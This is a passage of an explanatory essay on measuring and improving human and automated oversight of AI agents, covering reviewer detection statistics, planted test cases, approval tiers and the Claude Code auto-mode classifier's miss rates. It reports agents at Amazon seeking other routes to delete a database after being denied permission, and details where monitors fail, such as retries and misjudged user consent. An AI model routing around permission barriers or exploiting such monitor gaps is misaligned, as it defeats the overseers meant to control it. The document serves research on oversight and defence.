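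That exposure gives reviewers a reason to read, because they fear blame. In the earlier formula, it raises *b*, the trouble that approving a bad case brings. This can work if the reviewer has time and can recognise a bad case. It can't enable a Cigna doctor to review far more claims than anyone could read, though it does give that doctor a reason to resign. Nor would it have helped Grigorev, who read the destructive command but lacked the crucial fact.

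Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can do things that research suggests they mostly can't, such as reliably telling good algorithmic advice from bad. Green argues that these policies are worse than useless, because the promise of oversight lets agencies adopt flawed software they could not otherwise have justified. If the software then causes harm, attention turns to the front-line employee instead of the officials who bought it.

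Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review that case before the agency goes ahead. This puts the burden of proof before the first decision, rather than after a refusal as Colorado does.

His evidence supports that demand better than it supports a general conclusion that people can't oversee software. Yan's participants, for example, caught a far larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. Differences this large are a good reason to ask for evidence about each system, and they also mean that some systems would pass.

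Defenders of human review can reply that even a hurried official gives people someone to appeal to. Software can't take into account that an applicant was in hospital when the deadline passed, unless someone has designed it to. A named person can listen, make an exception and explain the result in public. Many people would find it degrading to have nobody to talk to, even if the software made fewer mistakes.

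This argument strongly supports having a person hear objections, but it is a much weaker defence of the person who signs the original decision, because they need not be the same person. Van Terheyden won his Cigna case only when a reviewer outside the company overruled its doctors.

A nominal reviewer can even make it harder for an applicant to get a proper review. Under Article 22, the UK Act and California's rules, people have a right to human intervention or appeal only if the first decision had no real human involvement. If a court or regulator mistakes a reviewer's three-second click for real involvement, the applicant can lose that right.

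## How to test whether reviewers are checking

An approval rate proves very little about whether reviewers examine their cases, because it depends mainly on how many cases deserve approval. So the rate does little to help a company prove that its reviewers are checking, as Uber had to in Amsterdam, and even a rate of 98% does little to help critics show that they are rubber-stamping.

Suppose 1% of cases are bad, and a careful reviewer catches 90% of them and wrongly refuses 1% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 cases, the reviewer correctly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses 99, for an approval rate of 98.1%. A colleague who refuses 1.9% of cases at random, without reading any, has the same approval rate but catches only about two of the 100 bad cases.

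Counting correct decisions is no better. The careful reviewer gets 98.9% of cases right, while someone who approves everything gets 99% right.

### Ability and suspicion

Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers use to separate sensitivity from the criterion, can tell these reviewers apart. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions from good cases form one bell curve, and those from bad cases form another, higher on the scale. The reviewer refuses any case whose impression passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations:

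***d′* = z(detection rate) − z(share of good cases refused)**

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the careful reviewer, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so *d′* is about 3.6. The random reviewer refuses 1.9% of both good and bad cases, so *d′* is 0. The criterion, *c*, is minus half the sum of the two z values. It is zero when the cut-off is midway between the curves, and it rises as the reviewer demands more evidence before refusing.

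| Reviewer | Bad cases refused | Good cases refused | Approval rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 98.1% | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Careful, reluctant to refuse | 70% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Careful, quick to refuse | 97.5% | 5% | 94.1% | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| Random | 1.9% | 1.9% | 98.1% | 0 | 2.1 |

The three careful reviewers are equally good at telling bad cases from good ones, yet one misses 30% of the bad cases and another misses 2.5%. Training reviewers to recognise bad cases wouldn't address that difference, but changing what happens to reviewers who refuse approval might.

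*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI work and gives a formula for the best cut-off. In the earlier invented example, a bad case costs $1,000 and a wrong refusal costs $10. With those costs, a reviewer should refuse as soon as a case seems about as typical of bad cases as of good ones. A reviewer with a *d′* of 3.6 who used this cut-off would catch 96% of bad cases and approve 95.5% of all cases, so the careful reviewer is slightly too reluctant to refuse.

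*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed analysing human oversight of AI in this way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also distinguishes between whether overseers have access to the relevant clues and whether they can pick them out. A low *d′* may therefore be due to a prompt that leaves out the relevant clue, as the one for `python3 setup.py` does.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (the ability to tell whether a theme was present) differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before deciding that a theme was present. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this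 change. Knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity but had no effect on how much evidence they needed. Each participant judged only 20 puzzles, and the study did not involve professional reviewers, so the result is mainly a reason to measure both sensitivity and the amount of evidence reviewers need in the workplace.

### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation needs cases with known answers to calculate either quantity. Airports have long planted such cases, but the idea is older. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

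Airports use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees a threat presses a button, and a message shows whether the software added it. If so, the screener checks the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The software also records misses, and under EU rules a screener who scores too low needs extra training.

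Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software planted an item in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners overall found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for planted images, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real items.

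A screener can also score well on planted items by raising the alarm constantly. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 cabin baggage screeners. When no planted item was present, some never raised the alarm and one did so for 19% of bags. Some of those alarms were probably justified. If none were, a screener with that alarm rate who caught 90% of planted items would have a *d′* (a measure of how well someone tells threats from harmless bags) of 2.2. A screener who caught as many but wrongly stopped only 1% of bags would have a *d′* of 3.6. Some systems for checked baggage also plant pictures of harmless bags, so that any alarm on them is known to be false.

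An organisation could run a similar test at an approval gate. Someone lists the kinds of harm that reviewers should catch, then writes several bad requests of each kind and some harmless ones that look similar. The software inserts them at random points, ensures that no planted action can run, and records the reviewers' decisions. If reviewers give reasons for their refusals, checking that they named the actual fault avoids giving credit to someone who refused a dangerous command only because its description was badly worded.

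A test with planted harms shows only whether reviewers catch those kinds of harm, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out. A reviewer who catches every planted deletion may still miss a leaked password.

### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose a reviewer misses a share *m* of bad cases. The chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a reviewer misses none of *n* planted cases:

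**95% upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3/*n***

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have had no complications so far in more than 30 patients. A reviewer must catch 60 planted bad cases in a row to support a claim that they miss fewer than 5% of bad cases, and 300 in a row to support a claim of fewer than 1%. If the reviewer misses one, the 5% claim requires more than 90 planted cases.

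A good reviewer can easily fail a test that requires catching 60 planted bad cases in a row. Someone who misses 2% of bad cases has only a 30% chance of passing. Poor review takes far fewer cases to detect. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad cases would miss three or more out of five planted ones less than 1% of the time.

An organisation can reach 60 faster by pooling several people's results, but the limit then applies to the team's average, and one member could still be approving everything.

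Ranking individual reviewers takes more cases. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, which took 214 images on average. A reviewer who answers 100 requests a day, 2.9% of them planted, would need about 74 working days to see 214 planted requests.

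Planted cases also need to be hard enough to tell reviewers apart. By the last half-year of the airport study, most screeners scored so well that their results differed little, and it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7.

Estimating *d′* also requires harmless cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* considers a reviewer who catches half of the bad cases and refuses 5% of the harmless ones. With 100 cases of each kind, the standard error of *d′* is about 0.25, and increasing the harmless cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16. A perfect score would make *d′* infinite, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* adds half a catch to the number of catches and one case to the number of cases. Ten catches out of ten then count as 95%.

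The bell curves are also an approximation. Hofer found that X-ray screeners' results deviated from them and recommended reporting a second index, *A′*, alongside *d′*.

### Reviewing real decisions again

A blind second review doesn't require anyone to write realistic fake cases. The organisation gives a random sample of decided cases to another reviewer, who doesn't know the first reviewer's answer. If the two disagree, a third person investigates.

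The sample has to be large because bad approvals are rare even when review is poor. In the opening example, about one in 1,000 of the careful reviewer's approvals is bad, compared with ten in 1,000 of the random reviewer's. If the second reviewer rechecks 300 approvals and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three implies that up to 1% of approvals could still be bad, which is the rate the organisation would expect with no review. It takes 1,500 approvals with no errors found to show that the rate is below 0.2%, which would mean reviewers catch about 80% of bad cases.

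Those figures assume that the second reviewer misses nothing. If the sample includes refusals as well as approvals, the organisation can estimate the first reviewer's detection rate without that assumption. Suppose the second reviewer finds 40 bad cases, and the first had refused 30 of them. The first reviewer's detection rate is then about 75%, whatever the second reviewer's rate, as long as the two miss cases independently. They often won't, because a well-disguised case is hard for both, so the real rate is probably lower.

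### Timing approvals and asking about them

Decision times are easy to collect, and an organisation can check all of them instead of a sample. It can compare each one with the time needed to read the request, as researchers did with Utah's warrants. At 650 words a minute, an unfamiliar request of 250 words takes at least 23 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approved it in five seconds can't have read it in full. An approval that took longer than 23 seconds doesn't prove that the reviewer read the request.

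*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the study mentioned earlier, in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking.

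Other signs of effort were less informative. Typing speed, cursor movement and heart rate didn't distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and eye movements weren't a reliable guide either. People who caught the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, against 43%), perhaps because they were reading. A manager who tracked clicks could therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

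Asking reviewers how confident they are can't replace testing them. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Self-ratings of thoroughness were slightly more useful. Sixteen participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught one defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught. However, the ratings could not be used to compare one participant's thoroughness with another's.

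Asking reviewers to explain past approvals can reveal what they understood. An auditor picks a few recent approvals at random and asks the reviewer what each action would do and what would have made them refuse it. Someone who approved `python3 setup.py` without opening the file can't describe what the script did.

These interviews can also distinguish failures that look the same in a log. Grigorev's answer, for instance, would have shown that he didn't know about the replaced state file. But people can invent good reasons afterwards or forget their real ones. Questions about specific facts are harder to bluff through than "Why did you approve this?", especially if the reviewer answers before seeing the case again. Twenty interviews may explain why reviewers miss things, but they are too few to estimate how often they do.

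### Detection over a shift

An overall detection rate can obscure a drop in detection late in a session. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study of airport screeners whose detection of planted images fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

An organisation can measure such a decline by giving each reviewer planted cases throughout the shift, as in the study design described earlier. If detection falls from 90% to 80%, the organisation needs about 200 planted cases in each half of the shift for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If it falls from 80% to 40%, about 20 in each half are enough.

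What a reviewer saw just before a case may matter as much as the time of day. In the coding study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, telling reviewers about a planted case will make them more alert for the next one, and planting cases close together will overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch.

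### How each test can go wrong

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate X-ray images of bags with planted threats, taken from real use at an airport. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a pistol lying on top of a small purse. A screener could score well by looking for odd edges and colours instead of weapons. At an approval gate, a planted command that names a folder the project doesn't have would be just as obvious. One check is to ask reviewers to guess which requests were planted and see whether they do better than chance.

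Planted cases also make bad requests more common. If 1% of real requests are bad and planted ones make up 3% of the total, reviewers see bad requests about four times as often. The experiments on rare targets suggest that this improves detection. The score is therefore a fair measure of review while the organisation is planting cases, but an organisation that stops after a one-month audit can't assume that detection will stay as high.

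If scores affect people's jobs, reviewers will try to raise their scores. They may memorise the bad planted cases, or refuse anything doubtful, which planting harmless cases would expose. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and scores still rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images.

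If reviewers are only waiting out a minimum review time, their approvals will probably cluster just above it, for short and long cases alike.

Testing is hardest when experts disagree about which cases are bad. The three simulated reviewers in Turan's study often disagreed, and even their majority matched Turan's own labels only 74% of the time. Against those labels, a reviewer who always sided with the majority would appear wrong about a quarter of the time. An organisation can restrict its planted cases to those a panel judges unanimously, but the score then covers only clear cases. For contested cases, it can measure whether reviewers agree with each other and with their own earlier answers. This shows whether they apply the same standard, but not whether the standard is good.

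### Figures worth publishing

A detection rate for reviewers leaves out the bad cases that never reach them. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies plant flaws throughout their agents' work and report the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. They found no published test of the staff who review what the monitors flag.

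They also want companies to report how long it takes to stop a problem. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reporting only the time to review would have made the response look much faster than it was.

The following short set of figures would cover most of what matters. The numbers are invented.

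| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Planted bad cases that reached a reviewer | 270 of 300 |
| Planted bad cases that the reviewer refused | 216 of 270 |
| Planted harmless cases that the reviewer refused | 12 of 1,200 |
| Bad cases that blind second review found among approvals | 3 of 1,500 |
| Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the case | 4% |
| Detection rate in the first and last hour of a shift | 82% and 76% |
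| Refusals that took effect too late to prevent the harm | 3% |

In this example, reviewers catch 80% of the planted cases they see, but the whole system catches only 72% because the software lets 30 through without review. The organisation should publish the counts as well as the percentages, because a perfect score on ten cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, while a perfect score on 300 is compatible with a rate of at most 1%.

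A company that reports its test results should also say who wrote the planted cases, since a company that writes its own can make them easy. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that outside assessors or government staff examine what companies report. Those assessors could write some of the planted cases and keep them secret until the test is over.

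## Ways to make review effective, and what they cost

When tests show that reviewers miss many bad cases, the right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a reviewer who has learned to expect harmless requests will still expect them after a rest break, and a better-designed prompt won't help someone with 600 requests to answer by the evening.

### Fewer requests

The surest way to remove the need for an approval request is to make the harmful action impossible. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which an agent can work without asking for approval, because it can't reach anything valuable. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends a broader version in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, in which fixed rules outside the language model determine which tools the agent can use, what it can do with them and which data it can reach. A malicious web page may trick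 the model into attempting a forbidden action, but it can't change the rules.

Sandboxing reduces the number of approval requests and the damage from any bad one that a reviewer misses. The main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic says someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Developers may also approve requests more freely because they trust the sandbox, which is reasonable only if it has no gaps.

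An agent may also look for a way around a barrier. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, describes agents that were supposed to upgrade a database but kept trying to delete and recreate it. When told they lacked permission, they looked for another route to the same result. Brandwine says that explaining that deletion would disrupt a live service worked much better, though the article gives no figures.

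Making actions reversible gives people more time to catch mistakes. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without any check, because developers can inspect and undo those edits later. But someone still has to notice the damage, and nobody can undo the leak of a customer's records.

People can also review larger pieces of work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest *batch review*, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work, then shows all the changes together. For code, AWS recommends running agents in sandboxes and requiring a person to approve the agents' changes before they enter the protected version of a project. In July 2026, a human reviewer stopped a harmful change at this kind of checkpoint, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

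Batching changes reduces interruptions but not necessarily the amount of reading. Forty changes of 250 words each add up to 10,000 words, or about 42 minutes at an ordinary reading speed, and a reviewer can skim one long document as easily as 40 short prompts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which shows that they engage with plans but does not establish that they catch more harm.

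There is little evidence that reducing the number of requests improves detection. After the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists overrode fewer of the rest, but this doesn't show that they caught more dangerous prescriptions. In Yan's experiment, participants whose requests were filtered from 18 down to 10 blocked slightly less overreach than those who saw all 18.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

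Sorting actions by their possible consequences should raise the share of requests reaching reviewers that deserve refusal. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests letting read-only operations run without approval and requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several people. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to someone else or the system applies a safe default, usually blocking the action.

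Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions an hour, of which 800 only read data, 180 are low-risk changes and 20 are high-risk. Under these tiers, people would get 200 requests an hour, and 90% of them would be low-risk. AWS's four principles advise against requiring human approval for routine, low-risk actions. Following that advice would leave 20 requests an hour, few enough for one person to spend nearly three minutes on each.

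The new danger is that an action ends up in the wrong tier. AWS wants fixed rules to override a language model's classification, because hostile text could cause the model to label a dangerous request as safe. Fixed rules can also fail, as the `devbox run` example showed, because they may match a command's wording but miss what the command does.

AWS also accepts standing approvals for routine operations, provided each one is revocable and covers a specific command or resource. It says nobody should issue blanket approvals, but many Claude Code users have issued them, for example by allowing any Python program to run.

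A company could instead let the agent decide when to ask, but models differ greatly in how readily they ask. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, April 2026) tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. Each model first predicted the person's decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt included a hint and its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 had been approved.

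Under the cost-loss rule described earlier, if a wrong action costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The researchers estimated each model's actual threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

| Model | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
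| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |

At an accuracy of 80%, GPT-5-mini would usually act, while the smaller GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. Among the Qwen models, the larger one escalated more readily, so size didn't predict the difference. A company that switches models could therefore overload its reviewers, or leave them with almost nothing to do, without changing any of its rules.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that errors cost four times as much as reviews only increased how often it made the right choice from 62% to 64%, but also letting it reason at length raised this to 79%. Training it on worked cost calculations raised the figure to 100%, even for movie recommendations, which it hadn't seen in training.

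The trained model only had to do the arithmetic to get that perfect score, because the prompt supplied the accuracy. Without that figure, it made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. An agent doing real work rarely gets a reliable figure for its chance of being right. Newer models may also behave differently, so a company should test the one it plans to use.

The right threshold also depends on the review backlog. If a backlog doubles the cost of a review in the example, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. Qwen responded only weakly to stated costs, which suggests that software outside the agent should make this adjustment. That software also needs a limit on the risk it lets through, because otherwise a backlog could lead it to automate dangerous decisions.

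### An automated first check

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a *classifier*, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. According to Anthropic, each proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, as do commands covered by the user's narrow allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately.
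3. For anything else, the classifier gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it sees no problem, the action runs.
4. If the quick verdict is to block, the classifier looks at the same evidence again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the program ends.

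The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier, and removed the results because hostile instructions usually enter through them. The drawback is that the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found by searching from one it made up.

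Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' ordinary work, on dangerous actions from real sessions in which the agent exceeded its instructions, and on artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| | False alarms in 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses among 52 real overreaching actions | Misses among 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
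| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions missed. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1% of blocked actions would be dangerous with the quick verdict alone, and 17% with both stages.

If, as in the earlier invented example, a bad action costs $1,000 and a wrong refusal costs $10, the second stage is worthwhile only when fewer than about one action in 130 is dangerous. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. If a retry costs 10 cents, the second stage is worthwhile only when fewer than about one action in 13,000 is dangerous.

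But false alarms also count towards the limit of 20 blocks. If they occurred at random, the quick verdict alone would reach that limit after about 235 ordinary actions, while the two stages together would reach it after 5,000. Without the second stage, developers on long tasks would again have to answer the permission prompts that auto mode is supposed to replace.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine actions out of 52, which is compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from 9% to 30%. Still, it suggests that real overreach may be harder to catch than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester experiment, of which auto mode missed 11%.

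In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not intend it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

Asking users to catch these errors may not help much unless the question looks different from an ordinary permission prompt. Although users know best what they meant, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed.

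Letting the agent try again after a block also gives the classifier more chances to miss a dangerous action. If the agent kept proposing equally dangerous actions, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one of the first three would get through 43% of the time. The real figure should be much lower, because the agent usually finds a safer route after a block.

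Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise account administrators before changing their default.

### Who checks the classifier

A classifier doesn't get tired, but its mistakes can affect every customer at once. If it misclassifies a common phrase, it can approve the same bad action in thousands of projects, whereas an inattentive developer endangers only the project they are working on.

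Anthropic asked Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for such weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

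Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen attacks are good evidence that the changes did more than fix the weaknesses Apollo had reported. They don't measure how often the classifier misses ordinary mistakes, which look different from deliberate attacks.

Another outside test doesn't show whether auto mode's classifier adds any protection. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, using 72 scenarios and trying each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or fewer than one attack in 720, so the models were resisting nearly all of these attacks without the classifier.

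Anthropic collaborated on Apollo's test and commissioned the one by Trajectory Labs. A customer can run its own test by planting dangerous actions in a sandbox and counting how many the classifier blocks. The customer should repeat the test whenever the model changes, since an update can change what the classifier misses.

When the classifier misses something, the user bears most of the consequences. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. At Amazon, according to The Next Web, the person who deployed an agent is responsible for any outage it causes. Each agent has its own identity, so the log shows the agent acting "on behalf of Eric" rather than Eric acting himself.

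This record is more accurate than an approval log that suggests Eric examined an action he never read. But it may still make him a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures he had little control over, if someone else chose the model, set its permissions and imposed the deadline. It is fair to hold him responsible only to the extent that he controlled those things.

### Helping the people who review

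Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies should put as much effort into supporting overseers as into making agents more capable. They list many ways to support overseers but don't test them. Earlier research gives some idea of what to expect from five of these methods.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Cost or new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular breaks | Tiredness | Half an hour's rest restored performance in Mackworth's clock experiment | Does little for people who expect harmless requests |
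| Rotating between tasks | Tiredness and monotony | Experiments on variety disagree | The next reviewer may not know what the agent has already done |
| Doing some work without AI | Loss of skill | Plausible, but nobody has measured it in people overseeing agents | Slower work |
| Planting bad cases permanently | Low expectations | Extra targets raised detection slightly in a letter search | Takes up review time |
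| Removing output targets | Pressure to hurry | Patent examiners granted weaker patents when they had less time | Longer queues or more staff |

Whether more information helps reviewers depends on the type of information. AWS recommends showing them the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences of the action. Anthropic found that its classifier was less accurate at judging overreach when its input included the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands. People may react differently, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can also increase people's misplaced trust.

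Review would be safer if it started with facts that the agent didn't write. For example, before `terraform destroy` runs, separate software could list the databases that the command will delete and show which ones customers are using. That list might have given Grigorev the fact he was missing. However, the company would have to build and maintain this software, and reviewers would need time to read its output.

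Having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer is meant to reduce deference, but it didn't help in the heart-sound trial. At a permission prompt, reviewers have nothing to judge until the agent proposes an action, so the nearest equivalent is setting rules in advance. People who did this in Yan's experiment blocked only 40% of overreach. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so they may switch such features off.

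Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the overseer from the person who gains from approval, because a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the agent's work has less reason to approve it. But a separate reviewer doesn't know exactly what the user wanted, and the classifier's most common error was misjudging what the user had agreed to. For a high-stakes action, the user could confirm that the action is what they intended while someone else checks whether it is dangerous, though this takes two people's time.

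The value of a second reviewer depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, where one request in 100 would cause $1,000 of damage, a careful reviewer catches 80% of the harmful requests. A second reviewer who caught 80% of those the first missed would prevent an average of $1.60 of damage per request, at a cost of about $1.50 in time and wrong refusals. If the second reviewer caught only half of them, the benefit would fall to $1.00 and the extra review would lose money.

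Two reviewers often miss the same things. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's.

Double reading also makes cases wait longer. Suppose two reviewers can each finish 20 cases an hour, and they split the 18 that arrive each hour evenly. In the simple queueing model, the average case takes about five and a half minutes, including waiting. If both reviewers have to read all 18, each one's decision takes 30 minutes on average, and the case has to wait for the slower one. A second reader therefore makes most sense for a small number of decisions where a mistake would do great harm.

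Organisations could also watch for signs of fading attention, such as review times that keep falling while approvals stay constant, and respond by giving reviewers a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance. An employer could use the same data in performance reviews, which would encourage reviewers to merely appear careful.

### Adding reviewers, slowing down or stopping

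All of these measures work only if reviewers have enough time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer that varies with the risk of the cases. It suggests setting this limit by tracking how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and what share of planted errors they catch. When the workload exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

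Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each sends four requests an hour that take a reviewer one minute to check carefully. To keep queues short, reviewers should be busy no more than 80% of the time, so each can handle 48 requests an hour. The company needs five reviewers to handle 200 requests an hour. At $60 an hour per reviewer, review adds $6 an hour to the cost of running each agent.

With only two reviewers, the company can run 24 agents. If an agent's work isn't worth an extra $6 an hour, the company should find a safe way to reduce the number of requests or not run the agent. Running all 50 agents with two reviewers looks cheaper only because the budget doesn't show the checks that the reviewers don't have time to do.

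Reviewers with more time don't necessarily review more carefully. Utah's rural judges had far fewer warrant applications than their colleagues in Salt Lake City but approved them just as quickly. A company that hires reviewers should therefore keep testing whether they catch more bad cases. Reid and colleagues propose giving reviewers the same cases once with plenty of time and once under a normal workload. If they catch far more with plenty of time, the workload is the problem. If they do badly both times, hiring more people with the same skills and information won't solve the problem.

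### Should people approve routine actions at all?

Brandwine thinks that asking people to approve agents' actions repeatedly is bound to fail. He says they start by doing a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after many false ones. The industry group CoSAI similarly warns that relying too much on human intervention can produce "security theater".

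The nurse comparison is only an analogy, and research on medical alerts found that people don't always stop responding to them. Anthropic has stronger evidence for replacing routine approvals, because it tested people and software on the same dangerous commands.

Both companies benefit if customers accept the argument. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that removing slow human checks makes it easier for customers to run thousands of agents on Amazon's services. He adds that this commercial interest is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't sell agents, though it doesn't make Brandwine wrong.

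Mitchell and colleagues think people oversee agents badly partly because developers design the systems around the agent's needs and neglect the reviewer's. Anthropic's testers saw ordinary permission prompts, so their results don't show what well-supported reviewers could do. Yan's participants caught a much larger share of bad actions under other conditions. But nobody has shown that better support could bring people close to auto mode's 89% on the commands Anthropic used, and until someone does, it is hard to justify having a person review every routine request.

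The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks and want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. AWS wants a person to decide whether an agent may change valuable live data, move money or send sensitive information outside the company. Anthropic also recommends human review for high-stakes changes. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how much routine work people should keep and whether people who give most of it up can stay competent at the difficult cases.

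In a 2026 joint report that followed a meeting in Singapore, more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and other organisations said that people cannot approve every step of an agent's longer tasks. They favoured human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, combined with monitoring, batch review and help from AI. People could relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

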